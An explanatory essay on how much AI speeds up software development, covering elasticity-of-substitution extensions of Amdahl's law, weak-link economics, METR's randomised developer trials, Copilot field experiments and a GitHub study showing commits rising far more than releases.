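The best division of the day is the one where an extra minute of coding adds as much value as an extra minute of other work. Before AI, the ratio of coding time to other time is P / (1 − P). After AI makes coding S times as fast, the best ratio is S^(σ−1) times that. Putting both divisions of time into the value function and dividing the new value by the old gives:

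Overall uplift in value = [P·S^(σ−1) + (1−P)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0, S^(σ−1) is 1/S and the outer power is −1, so the formula becomes 1 / ((1 − P) + P/S), which is Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, the outer power requires dividing by zero, but the result approaches S^P as σ approaches 1. At σ = 2, the formula becomes P·S + (1 − P).

If coding was 30% of the job and AI makes it five times as fast, the results are:

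| σ | Coding share after AI | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks | Limit on value as S grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 1.32 | 1.44 | 1.64 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 30% | 1.32 | 1.62 | 2.20 | None |
| 2 | 68% | 1.32 | 2.20 | 3.73 | None |

Amdahl's law gives the correct gain in value only when σ = 0. At higher σ, it understates the gain, while counting the hours that the new tasks would have taken by hand overstates it. Cunningham can therefore guess that AI mostly helps with tasks that substitute for other work and still think that his own productivity has risen by much less than the time savings suggest. He writes that AI lets him complete 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but mostly by speeding up tasks such as literature reviews and fact checking that he wouldn't otherwise have spent the time on.

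In one of his examples, he spends five minutes a day on literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. His output has nearly doubled when measured on new tasks. If he had always spent five minutes a day on reviews, and AI only let him do more of them in that time, then σ = 1. P is then about 1% and S is 96, so value rises by a factor of 96^0.0104, a gain of about 5%.

### When there is a ceiling

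Whether the gain has a ceiling depends on whether σ is below 1. If it is, S^(σ−1) shrinks towards zero as coding gets faster, and the uplift in value approaches:

Ceiling = (1 / (1 − P))^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0, the ceiling is the familiar 1 / (1 − P). It rises with σ, slowly at first. With a coding share of 30%, the ceiling is 1.43 at σ = 0, 2.04 at σ = 0.5 and about 35 at σ = 0.9. An estimate from public code repositories puts σ at about 0.25, which would make the ceiling 1.61.

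At σ = 1 or above, the gain in value has no ceiling, but large gains still require much larger speedups. With P = 30%, an eightfold gain would require AI to make coding 1,024 times as fast at σ = 1, or about 24 times as fast at σ = 2. At σ = 0.5, no coding speed would be enough. Kwa (2026) also relies on a model of this kind for its inference from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code output.

The right σ probably depends on how much choice developers have over what they build. The bank's download feature needs a certain amount of design, code, testing and review, and extra code can't replace the review, so σ is close to zero within that feature. Over a year, the bank could raise σ by choosing projects that need a lot of code and little review, such as internal tools. A team with a fixed list of features should therefore expect gains closer to those Amdahl's law predicts than a team that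 can choose what to build.

As with Amdahl's law, using a share measured after AI as P can give the wrong answer. Suppose AI makes an activity five times as fast, and the activity takes 10% of working time. If that was its share before AI, the gain in value is 8.7% at σ = 0 and 40% at σ = 2. If it is the share after AI, the gain is 40% at σ = 0 and 8.7% at σ = 2. At σ = 0, an activity that still takes 10% of the day after a fivefold speedup must have taken 36% before, so speeding it up saved a lot of time. σ can be calculated from S and the shares before and after AI.

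S can also mislead, because it has to apply to the whole activity. METR points out that people choose to use AI on the tasks where it helps most. If AI makes a translator five times as fast on the paragraphs they give it but no faster on most of their translation work, using S = 5 for all translation would overstate the gain.

Finally, the formula assumes that σ stays the same however much faster the activity becomes. Cunningham doubts this for large speedups and gives the example of a machine that turns lead into gold. People hardly ever use gold in place of steel at today's price, but they would make many things from it if it became cheap enough. Someone who measured σ at today's price would miss this. Cadillac tasks follow the same pattern, since people do none of them until the time they take falls below some threshold and then do many. For these tasks, it is better to ask what people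 would have done at each speed than to assume a single σ.

### Weak links

Economists have used a σ below 1 to argue that AI will raise output slowly even if it becomes extremely good at some tasks. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

The idea goes back to *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), which models production as a series of tasks where a mistake in any one can spoil the result. O-rings are the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The qualities of the tasks multiply, so if a product needs ten tasks and each goes right 90% of the time, the whole product comes out right only 35% of the time. Making nine of the tasks perfect raises this to 90%, and raising it further requires improving the tenth.

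Computers are the usual example of weak links in the wider economy. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which one.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put σ between tasks at 0.3. They rely partly on studies of how easily machines replace labour. These studies mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, which Jones and Tonetti treat as upper limits on σ between tasks. They also note that the share of American business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, while computing power grew enormously. If σ were above 1, that share would have risen as computing became cheaper.

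Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. On these assumptions, Jones and Tonetti calculate that making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by 18% at σ = 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti's formula gives smaller gains than Cunningham's because it holds the amount of other work fixed. A developer who no longer needs to write code can spend the time on something else, but they don't move the people and machines that used to make software into other industries. If they did, the 2% gain at σ = 0.5 would be about 4%. Their σ also describes an entire economy, so it is only weak evidence about the σ for one developer's work.

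### What happens to a partly automated job

If a job has weak links, most of the gain comes from automating its last parts. At σ = 0, if automated tasks take no time and the worker can fill the day with the remaining ones, automating half of a job doubles output, automating 90% raises it tenfold, and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold. A company that has automated half of its developers' work may therefore be much less than halfway to the gains it expects.

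Learning can delay the gain further. The working paper *Workflows and Automation* considers jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few of these tasks may add little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. A developer might keep writing code so they can still review it.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who spends the time saved on doing the remaining tasks better instead of doing more of them. If AI takes over a lawyer's document review, the lawyer can think longer about strategy. Suppose two tasks remain and the extra time makes each 20% better. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, the result is worth 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as much, even if the lawyer handles no more cases. Measures of time saved or quantity produced would miss this gain.

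Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' pay, because the work that remains becomes more valuable. Jones gives radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Jones expects the opposite for jobs that AI can do completely, such as driving for Uber. Pay and employment also depend on demand. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that if clients don't want more or better legal work, automating 90% of it may mean fewer lawyers.

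### How AI could get past weak links

The weak-link argument fails if AI can do all the essential tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth then accelerates until incomes become infinite by about 2060, assuming machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry. If people must always do even a small share of those tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at them.

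Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is therefore about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that economists forecast much less growth than AI companies do mainly because economists believe in bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects automation to come sooner than in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, and therefore forecasts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in that scenario.

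A company may also be able to remove a bottleneck by reorganising the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models jobs in which every step is necessary, so σ between steps is zero. In its example, a data scientist fetches data, analyses it and drafts a report. The data scientist has to check AI's work three times if AI does each step separately, but only checks the final report if AI does all three in a row. It can then make sense to give AI a step that a person would do better, because putting a person in the middle of the chain would add another check.

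Chaining reduces the checking time that, under Amdahl's law, would otherwise limit the overall speedup. Demirer and colleagues find some evidence that companies already chain steps, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighboring ones. This evidence is about how companies use AI and doesn't measure how much they gain from it.

Chains also require reliable AI. If AI gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets three steps in a row right 86% of the time, but 20 steps only 36%. At 99% per step, it would get all 20 right 82% of the time. Small improvements in AI may therefore raise output little until they make a longer chain worthwhile, which can remove several human checks at once.

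## Randomised experiments with software developers

Applying Amdahl's law requires knowing how much faster AI makes developers at their tasks, and randomised experiments are the most reliable way to measure this. In early experiments, autocomplete tools made developers faster. In 2025 METR tested more capable tools on experienced developers working on their own projects, and found that AI slowed them down. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers were no longer willing to work without AI.

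### Early trials of autocomplete

The 55.8% gain that GitHub reports for Copilot comes from an experiment by researchers at GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and MIT. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues had 95 developers write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript as quickly as they could. Those randomly given Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161.

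"55.8% faster" means that the Copilot users took 55.8% less time, so they were 2.26 times as fast. The estimate was very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 21% to 89% less time, or from about 1.3 to 9 times as fast. Less experienced developers gained more than experienced ones.

The exercise probably favoured AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the developers could see the automatic tests their server had to pass, and that AI models have probably trained on many similar programs. Even if Copilot helped as much with real code, the gain over a whole job would be much smaller. In the Microsoft survey from before generative AI, coding took 17% of the day, or 39% with bug fixing and testing. If that work went 2.26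 times as fast, the whole job would go 1.10 to 1.28 times as fast.

Three field experiments with Copilot gave a result in that range, though they measured something different. Researchers from Microsoft and several universities, including two who had worked on the GitHub experiment, gave Copilot to some developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, and counted the pull requests that all the developers in the study completed in their normal work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined the results for 4,867 developers and estimated that using Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

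The gains also differed between companies. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), developers with access to Copilot completed 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft, but only 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. Both ranges are below 26%, probably in part because many developers with access did not use the tool. Researchers can adjust for this. If 60% of a group use a tool and the group's output rises by 15%, the users' output must have risen by about 25%, provided the tool had no effect on the rest. The adjustment also magnifies any error in the 15%.

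Junior developers accounted for most of the gain. According to the summary in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), senior developers who knew their code well had little or no measurable speedup.

Developers can complete more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, so some of the 26% increase may not be extra work. Timing a set exercise avoids this problem. However, the trials that counted pull requests covered real jobs over a long period, and developers could decide what to do with any time they saved.

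The models behind both results were weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current tools. However, METR's trial found the same pattern of smaller gains for people who knew their code well.

### METR's trial in early 2025

METR wanted to measure how fast developers did real work, without letting AI change what counted as a task. It recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

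Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and split anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers had already defined the tasks, they could not make AI look better by splitting the work more finely afterwards.

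When a task allowed AI, developers could use any tool they chose, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a chat assistant and an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models then available. They usually recorded their screens, and reported how long they worked on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but Becker and colleagues corrected for task difficulty because the developers' own forecasts suggested that the AI-allowed tasks were slightly harder.

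The trial timed whole tasks, including reading code, testing and revising, so its result is the speedup for the overall task, not for typing code. A 19% increase in time corresponds to a speedup factor of 1 / 1.19 = 0.84.

### Believing in a speedup that did not happen

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, whose predictions were even further off. The economists predicted a 39% saving and the machine learning experts predicted 38%.

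Like survey respondents, the developers had to guess how long a task would have taken without AI. If a task took 71 minutes with AI, it would have taken about 60 minutes without it, by METR's estimate. A developer who thinks AI saved 20% of the time must believe the task would have taken 89 minutes.

The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones, though they were wrong about the effect of AI. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

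In GitHub's experiment, by contrast, participants underestimated their gain, putting it at about 35% on average when the measured figure was 55.8%. Subtracting a standard amount from people's estimates therefore would not reliably correct them. This is a reason for caution about later surveys, including one by METR in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast.

### What slowed the developers down

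Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using screen recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five and evidence against six. For the other ten, the evidence was mixed, unclear or missing. They call this analysis speculative because the trial was too small to test each explanation separately.

To see how developers spent their time, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, and 84 of those hours were reliable enough to analyse. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking what it produced, and doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on AI-allowed tasks, and waiting took 4%.

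Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, so much of their checking was of code they then rejected. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and solving it by hand. Accepted code also needed work. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

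The developers' knowledge of their projects left AI less room to help. The slowdown was larger on tasks they rated as familiar and on those they could do without looking things up. AI could be very useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer who was new to Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change, thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI.

The size of the code and the unwritten knowledge behind it made the AI's task harder. Developers reported that it made strange edits elsewhere in large files or put changes in the wrong place. One said his project had to keep a particular line of code for an unusual case of compatibility with older versions. He knew this from experience, but the model had no way to get that information.

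The developers were free to stop using AI whenever it was unhelpful, and none of this would have slowed them if they had. Becker and colleagues therefore count over-optimism as one of the five causes, since someone who believes that AI saves 20% of their time has no reason to stop using it.

The evidence did not support several simpler explanations for the slowdown. Most developers used similar code editors with and without AI and still took 24% longer with AI, so an unfamiliar editor was probably not the cause. The researchers found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. Other analyses of the data also showed a slowdown.

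It is less clear whether the developers gained anything from the extra time. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, which could mean they did more than the tasks required. But that difference could be due to chance, and developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others. Code quality looked similar with and without AI. Some developers found the work less tiring with AI, and many kept using Cursor afterwards. Making work easier can justify using a slower tool, but it is a different benefit from the one vendors advertise.

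### Was it the tool, or the sample?

Only seven of the 16 developers (44%) had used Cursor before, although 93% had used tools such as ChatGPT. Becker and colleagues checked whether the slowdown lessened with practice. They found that developers with earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much as those without, and they saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The comparison is weak because so few developers had used Cursor before, and the researchers accept that much longer experience could have produced a speedup.

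The small sample matters even more for conclusions about other developers. The interval from 2% to 39% reflects uncertainty about people and tasks like those in the trial, not about how the effect of AI varies between settings. *Modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, calculates what would follow if that variation were as large as it is in medical and economic trials. Repeated trials could then give anything from 55% less time to 193% more. The chance that AI slowed developers down on average was between 66% and 79%, which is some evidence of a slowdown but far from proof.

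Those figures depend on an assumption borrowed from other fields, but the general point is sound. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slowed most developers in early 2025. They consider their results compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and estimate that some of their participants worked faster with AI.

The trial is stronger evidence about developers' perception of their own speed. Experienced professionals used AI for many hours and still misjudged whether it made them faster. It matters less for this finding that their projects were unusual.

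### The follow-up in late 2025

METR started a second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and newer projects. Together they provided data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. By then, agents that run in a developer's terminal, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had become common.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results as changes in the time a task takes, so a negative number means developers were faster with AI.

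| Trial | Change in time | Confidence interval | Overall speedup on tasks | Interval for speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

People have misread these numbers in both directions. The estimate for the original group went from 19% more time to 18% less in the follow-up, but METR described the second result as "a speedup of -18%", which literally means a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, states that the follow-up left this estimate "essentially unchanged", apparently based on that literal reading.

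Bowley (2026) warns in *METR's developer productivity research* against treating the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Both of the follow-up's confidence intervals include zero, so the data do not rule out that AI made no difference or slowed developers slightly.

The evidence that the effect changed is somewhat stronger than the evidence of a speedup. The intervals for the original trial and the returning developers overlap only between 2% and 9% more time, so it is somewhat unlikely that the true effect was the same in both. But the ten developers who returned may not be typical of the original 16, and METR has a more serious reason to distrust the new figures.

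### Refusing to work without AI

A randomised trial of AI needs people who will do some of their work without it. By late 2025, more developers were telling METR that they would not work without AI on half of their tasks, even for pay. Those who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing from the trial. One of the original participants was "torn" between helping with the research and continuing to use AI.

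Other developers took part but held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had done this. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% for seven of them and by half for the other three, which saves 3.7 of the 20 hours, or 18.5%. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, the measured saving is only 5%. For this reason, METR (2026) believes its figures are probably a lower bound on the gain for these developers.

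This argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. Developers may also refuse to give up AI because it makes work more pleasant. However, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) found that developers' expectations were somewhat informative. On tasks where they predicted that AI would save at least an hour, the estimated speedup was 12%, compared with 5% on other tasks. When the same reanalysis filled in the missing tasks and developers using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, the overall estimate rose from 6% to about 20%, still far below the gains that vendors advertise.

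METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also played a part, because it left developers with less compensation for accepting slower work. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but the trial cannot separate the two.

Agents also made time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. If they count all the time until the agent finishes, AI looks slower than it is, but if they count only the minutes they spent on the task, they may leave out time lost to switching back and forth.

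The two groups of tasks also did not stay comparable after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others said the quality of their finished work differed between the two groups, for example in how many tests they wrote.

METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more. Measuring the speedup is likely to get harder as AI improves. METR (2026) noted in another post that randomised trials become more expensive as people lose more by working without AI.

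There are ways around this, but each has drawbacks. Researchers could pay more and run shorter trials. They could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, so that nobody chooses tasks based on whether AI might be allowed for them. But people who rely on AI would be even less willing to join, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect. Researchers could instead give everyone the same task, which stops developers from withholding work but is less realistic than studying them on their own projects.

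### Comparing two models on one task

METR tried the third option in late 2026 and also avoided asking anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants randomly received one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is additional training that adapts an existing AI model to a purpose.)

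People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. This is the gain from using a better model, whereas METR's earlier trials measured the effect of having AI at all.

Fable 5's speedup over working by hand would be 1.8 times the speedup from Opus 4.6, which the pilot did not measure. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, the figure would stay at 1.8.

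The task should also suit AI, because an agent can run the script after every change and see at once whether it became faster. Checking whether the bank's download feature is what its customers wanted takes longer. The pilot counted only hours of human work, so the time an agent spent running alone added nothing to the total. This is a sensible way to measure labour, but it leaves out waiting time and the cost of running the model.

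Even so, the result is a reason not to apply METR's 2025 figures to current tools. If one generation of models can be 1.8 times as fast as another at the same task, a trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a poor guide to work in late 2026.

### Other trials of agents

Few other researchers appear to have randomised professional developers' access to agents, though some have compared agents with other AI tools in smaller studies. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues recruited regular users of copilots, which complete code or answer questions, and had them work with an agent as well. The agent reduced the effort needed to finish tasks and helped participants with some they might not have managed otherwise, but they did not always understand what it was doing.

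*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) also reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. Developers who understand their code less well may find it harder to fix or extend later. An experiment that stops timing when the task is finished would record the productivity gain but miss this later difficulty.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a much larger trial of an agent, though with social scientists instead of software developers. The company randomly assigned 400 researchers to receive two months of free access to Claude Code, its coding agent, and followed them and a control group for six months. None of the participants had been using coding agents before. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

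Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper, so the lack of extra papers does not show that the extra projects will never produce any. The two groups also differed only moderately in their use of AI. For instance, 42% of those with access used it for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. A trial in which nobody in the control group used AI might have found a larger effect. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had no commercial reason to understate the tool's benefits.

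Anthropic separately followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own. These adopters produced more research than non-adopters, but a selection effect could explain some or all of the difference.

### From single tasks to teams and releases

Trials like METR's measure how long one developer works on a task that someone has already decided to do. They therefore estimate how AI changes the time spent on work that would have been done anyway. They leave out "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI is available, whether those tasks are valuable or not.

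The trials also leave out most of the work a task creates for other people. METR counted the time participants spent on revisions after review but not the time reviewers spent, so its results exclude any extra review time that AI causes.

AI's effect on a shared review queue is harder to measure, even for researchers who track delays. Suppose the bank's developers use AI on half of their features, chosen at random, and submit so many pull requests that every review starts a day later. Features built without AI wait the extra day too, so the two groups show no difference in waiting time, although AI has delayed both. To detect this delay, researchers would have to randomise by team, using many teams that do not share reviewers.

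Trials of single tasks cannot show how developers use the time they save. The field experiments at Microsoft and Accenture covered this by counting output over a longer period, but they measured that output in pull requests, not releases.

Records from companies and public projects cover more of the development process than experiments do, but they provide weaker evidence about cause. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) used data from 718 firms and found that agents raised coding productivity, but code review limited the gain in finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes another study in which developers with AI wrote much more code, but the amount of software they released did not rise as much.

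## Public repositories: from code written to software released

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the study that MIT Sloan describes, is the most detailed attempt so far to follow the effect of AI from the writing of code to its release. It uses public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for hosting code, and estimates that adopting all three generations of AI tools raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%.

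### Matching adopters to developers a year earlier

GitHub doesn't show who uses AI, so the researchers relied on other evidence. Microsoft gave them records of who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete, and who later used its interactive agent. They identified Claude Code users by the first time each saved a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for the agent. Autonomous agents were easier to find because they open pull requests under recognisable names.

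The researchers paired each adopter with a developer who had never visibly used any of these tools and who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. (For the two Copilot tools, both people needed a commit and a pull request in the same week of their respective years.) They chose the eligible developer whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's. They then compared how much each person's activity changed from its average in those weeks. If an adopter went from 4 commits a week to 10 while the partner went from 4 to 5, the estimated effect is 150% − 25% = 125%.

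Many developers with no visible AI use in 2025 were probably using it privately, and those who really weren't may have been less active in general. Choosing partners from 2024 instead of 2025 avoids both problems, but anything else that made developers busier in 2025 than in 2024 then counts as an effect of AI. Many of these partners would also have had autocomplete and chatbots, so the estimates for agents measure the gain over those tools, not over working without AI.

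### From lines of code to releases

The effects shrink towards the end of the process. These are the estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
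| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No estimate | +30% |

The study's best-known figures add together the effects of different tools. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when interactive agents are added, and 180% with all three tools. With all three, projects rise by about 50% and releases by about 30%. People also quote the contrast between 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases, but those figures are for interactive agents alone.

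The 180% total is approximate because it comes from adding the percentages together, and the researchers did not observe it in any one group. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who subscribed in 2022, and the others come from people who adopted agents in 2025. A developer who gained 36% from autocomplete and then 109% from an interactive agent would make 1.36 × 2.09 = 2.84 times as many commits, but adding the gains gives 2.45.

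The 30% figure for releases excludes autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. It may still include some of their effect, because many of the developers studied for the 20% estimate also used autonomous agents, and the researchers could not divide credit for a release between a person and an agent.

All these figures are averages of individual percentage changes, so a hobbyist counts as much as a full-time programmer. Suppose one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 40 to 44. Their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 14% more commits. The difference matters here because the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged 21.

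The gap was wider when Demirer and colleagues estimated changes in the number of commits and then converted them to percentages. By this method, the top 10% of developers by commits before adoption gained 12%, and the top 10% by releases showed no gain in releases. A company's programmers probably have more in common with these developers than with someone who commits code twice a month.

### Were the adopters about to be busy anyway?

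People often try a new tool when they start a new project, so they would write more code in the following weeks even if the tool did nothing. Choosing partners who had opened a pull request on the matching date helps, since both people were active that day. But a pull request often comes at the end of a piece of work, while setting up a new tool is more likely to come at the beginning. Adopters and partners followed similar trends before adoption, which reduces concern about other differences between them but not about this one. If someone starts a project on the day they install Claude Code, their earlier activity won't show it.

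To see how much busyness could explain, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription with extra features) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run). They traced Docker adoption the same way as Claude Code adoption, by the first appearance of a configuration file. Adopters of both products had a burst of activity that mostly faded within about five weeks. After 21 to 30 weeks, Docker's adopters were still making 23% more commits. GitHub Pro's adopters were making 14% more, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

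Docker may itself make developers more productive, so busyness alone probably accounts for less than the full 23% increase. Even if it accounted for all of it, interactive agents would still have raised commits by 86% (109% − 23%).

The same calculation is much less favourable for releases. Docker's adopters had 12% more releases, compared with 10% for autocomplete and 20% for interactive agents. Subtracting Docker's figure leaves no increase for autocomplete and 8% for interactive agents, with a 95% confidence interval of about −3% to +18%. This subtraction may understate AI's effect, because Docker makes software easier to run elsewhere and may itself have led to more releases. Still, the evidence that AI raised releases is much weaker than the evidence that it raised commits.

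Docker also had a smaller effect on releases than on code, with 183% more lines, 23% more commits and 12% more releases. Some of the decline from code to releases therefore seems to happen when developers adopt any new tool.

Much of the increase in coding was probably real. It lasted 30 weeks, far longer than the bursts after adopting Docker or GitHub Pro. Among people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain levelled off in mid-2025 and then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, that November. These developers' personal schedules are unlikely to have followed Anthropic's release dates. The 36% estimate for autocomplete is also compatible with the 26% from the field experiments with Copilot, which counted pull requests.

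### What counts as a release

For each week, Demirer and colleagues took the projects a developer had contributed to over the past 12 weeks and counted how many of them put out at least one release. A release counted even if the developer hadn't made it or written anything in it.

Under this definition, someone who contributes to more projects gets credit for more releases, even if no project releases more often than before. Users of interactive agents worked on 26% more projects and had 20% more releases, so the additional projects could account for the whole increase in releases.

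The count could also miss real gains because it doesn't measure what each release contains. If the bank from the earlier examples updates its app once a month and AI lets it include five new features each time instead of two, its customers are better off but the number of releases stays the same.

The estimates for releases and commits also come from different groups of developers. Calculating a percentage change in releases required at least one release in the 11 weeks before adoption, and only about 12% of developers who adopted agents had one. These developers were probably more active than the rest, and more active developers gained less at every stage. Part of the drop from 180% to 30% may therefore come from comparing a less active group with a more active one.

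The results also differ by tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code's adopters but by only 1% among users of Copilot's interactive agent. Adopters of OpenAI's Codex made 94% more commits, not counting the agent's, but their releases did not increase. The average of 20% therefore does not describe every group. These figures do not show which tool is best, because the tools attracted different kinds of developers.

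### A chain of bottlenecks

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of six stages: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort. Commits go into a pull request, for example, but someone also has to decide what belongs in it and check that it works. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of:

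Gain = [θ·A^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−θ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when the previous stage produces 1% more, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, now between the previous stage's output and human effort. The formula resembles the one for a worker who shifts time between tasks, except that nobody can move from coding to review.

The researchers chose the values that best fitted the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. They got θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes (σ−1)/σ equal to −3. Autocomplete's adopters changed 3.28 times as many lines, so the predicted gain in files is (0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) = 1.54. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives the gain in commits, and so on:

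| Stage | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 1.54 | 1.51 |
| Commits | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Pull requests | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Projects | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Releases | 1.09 | 1.10 |

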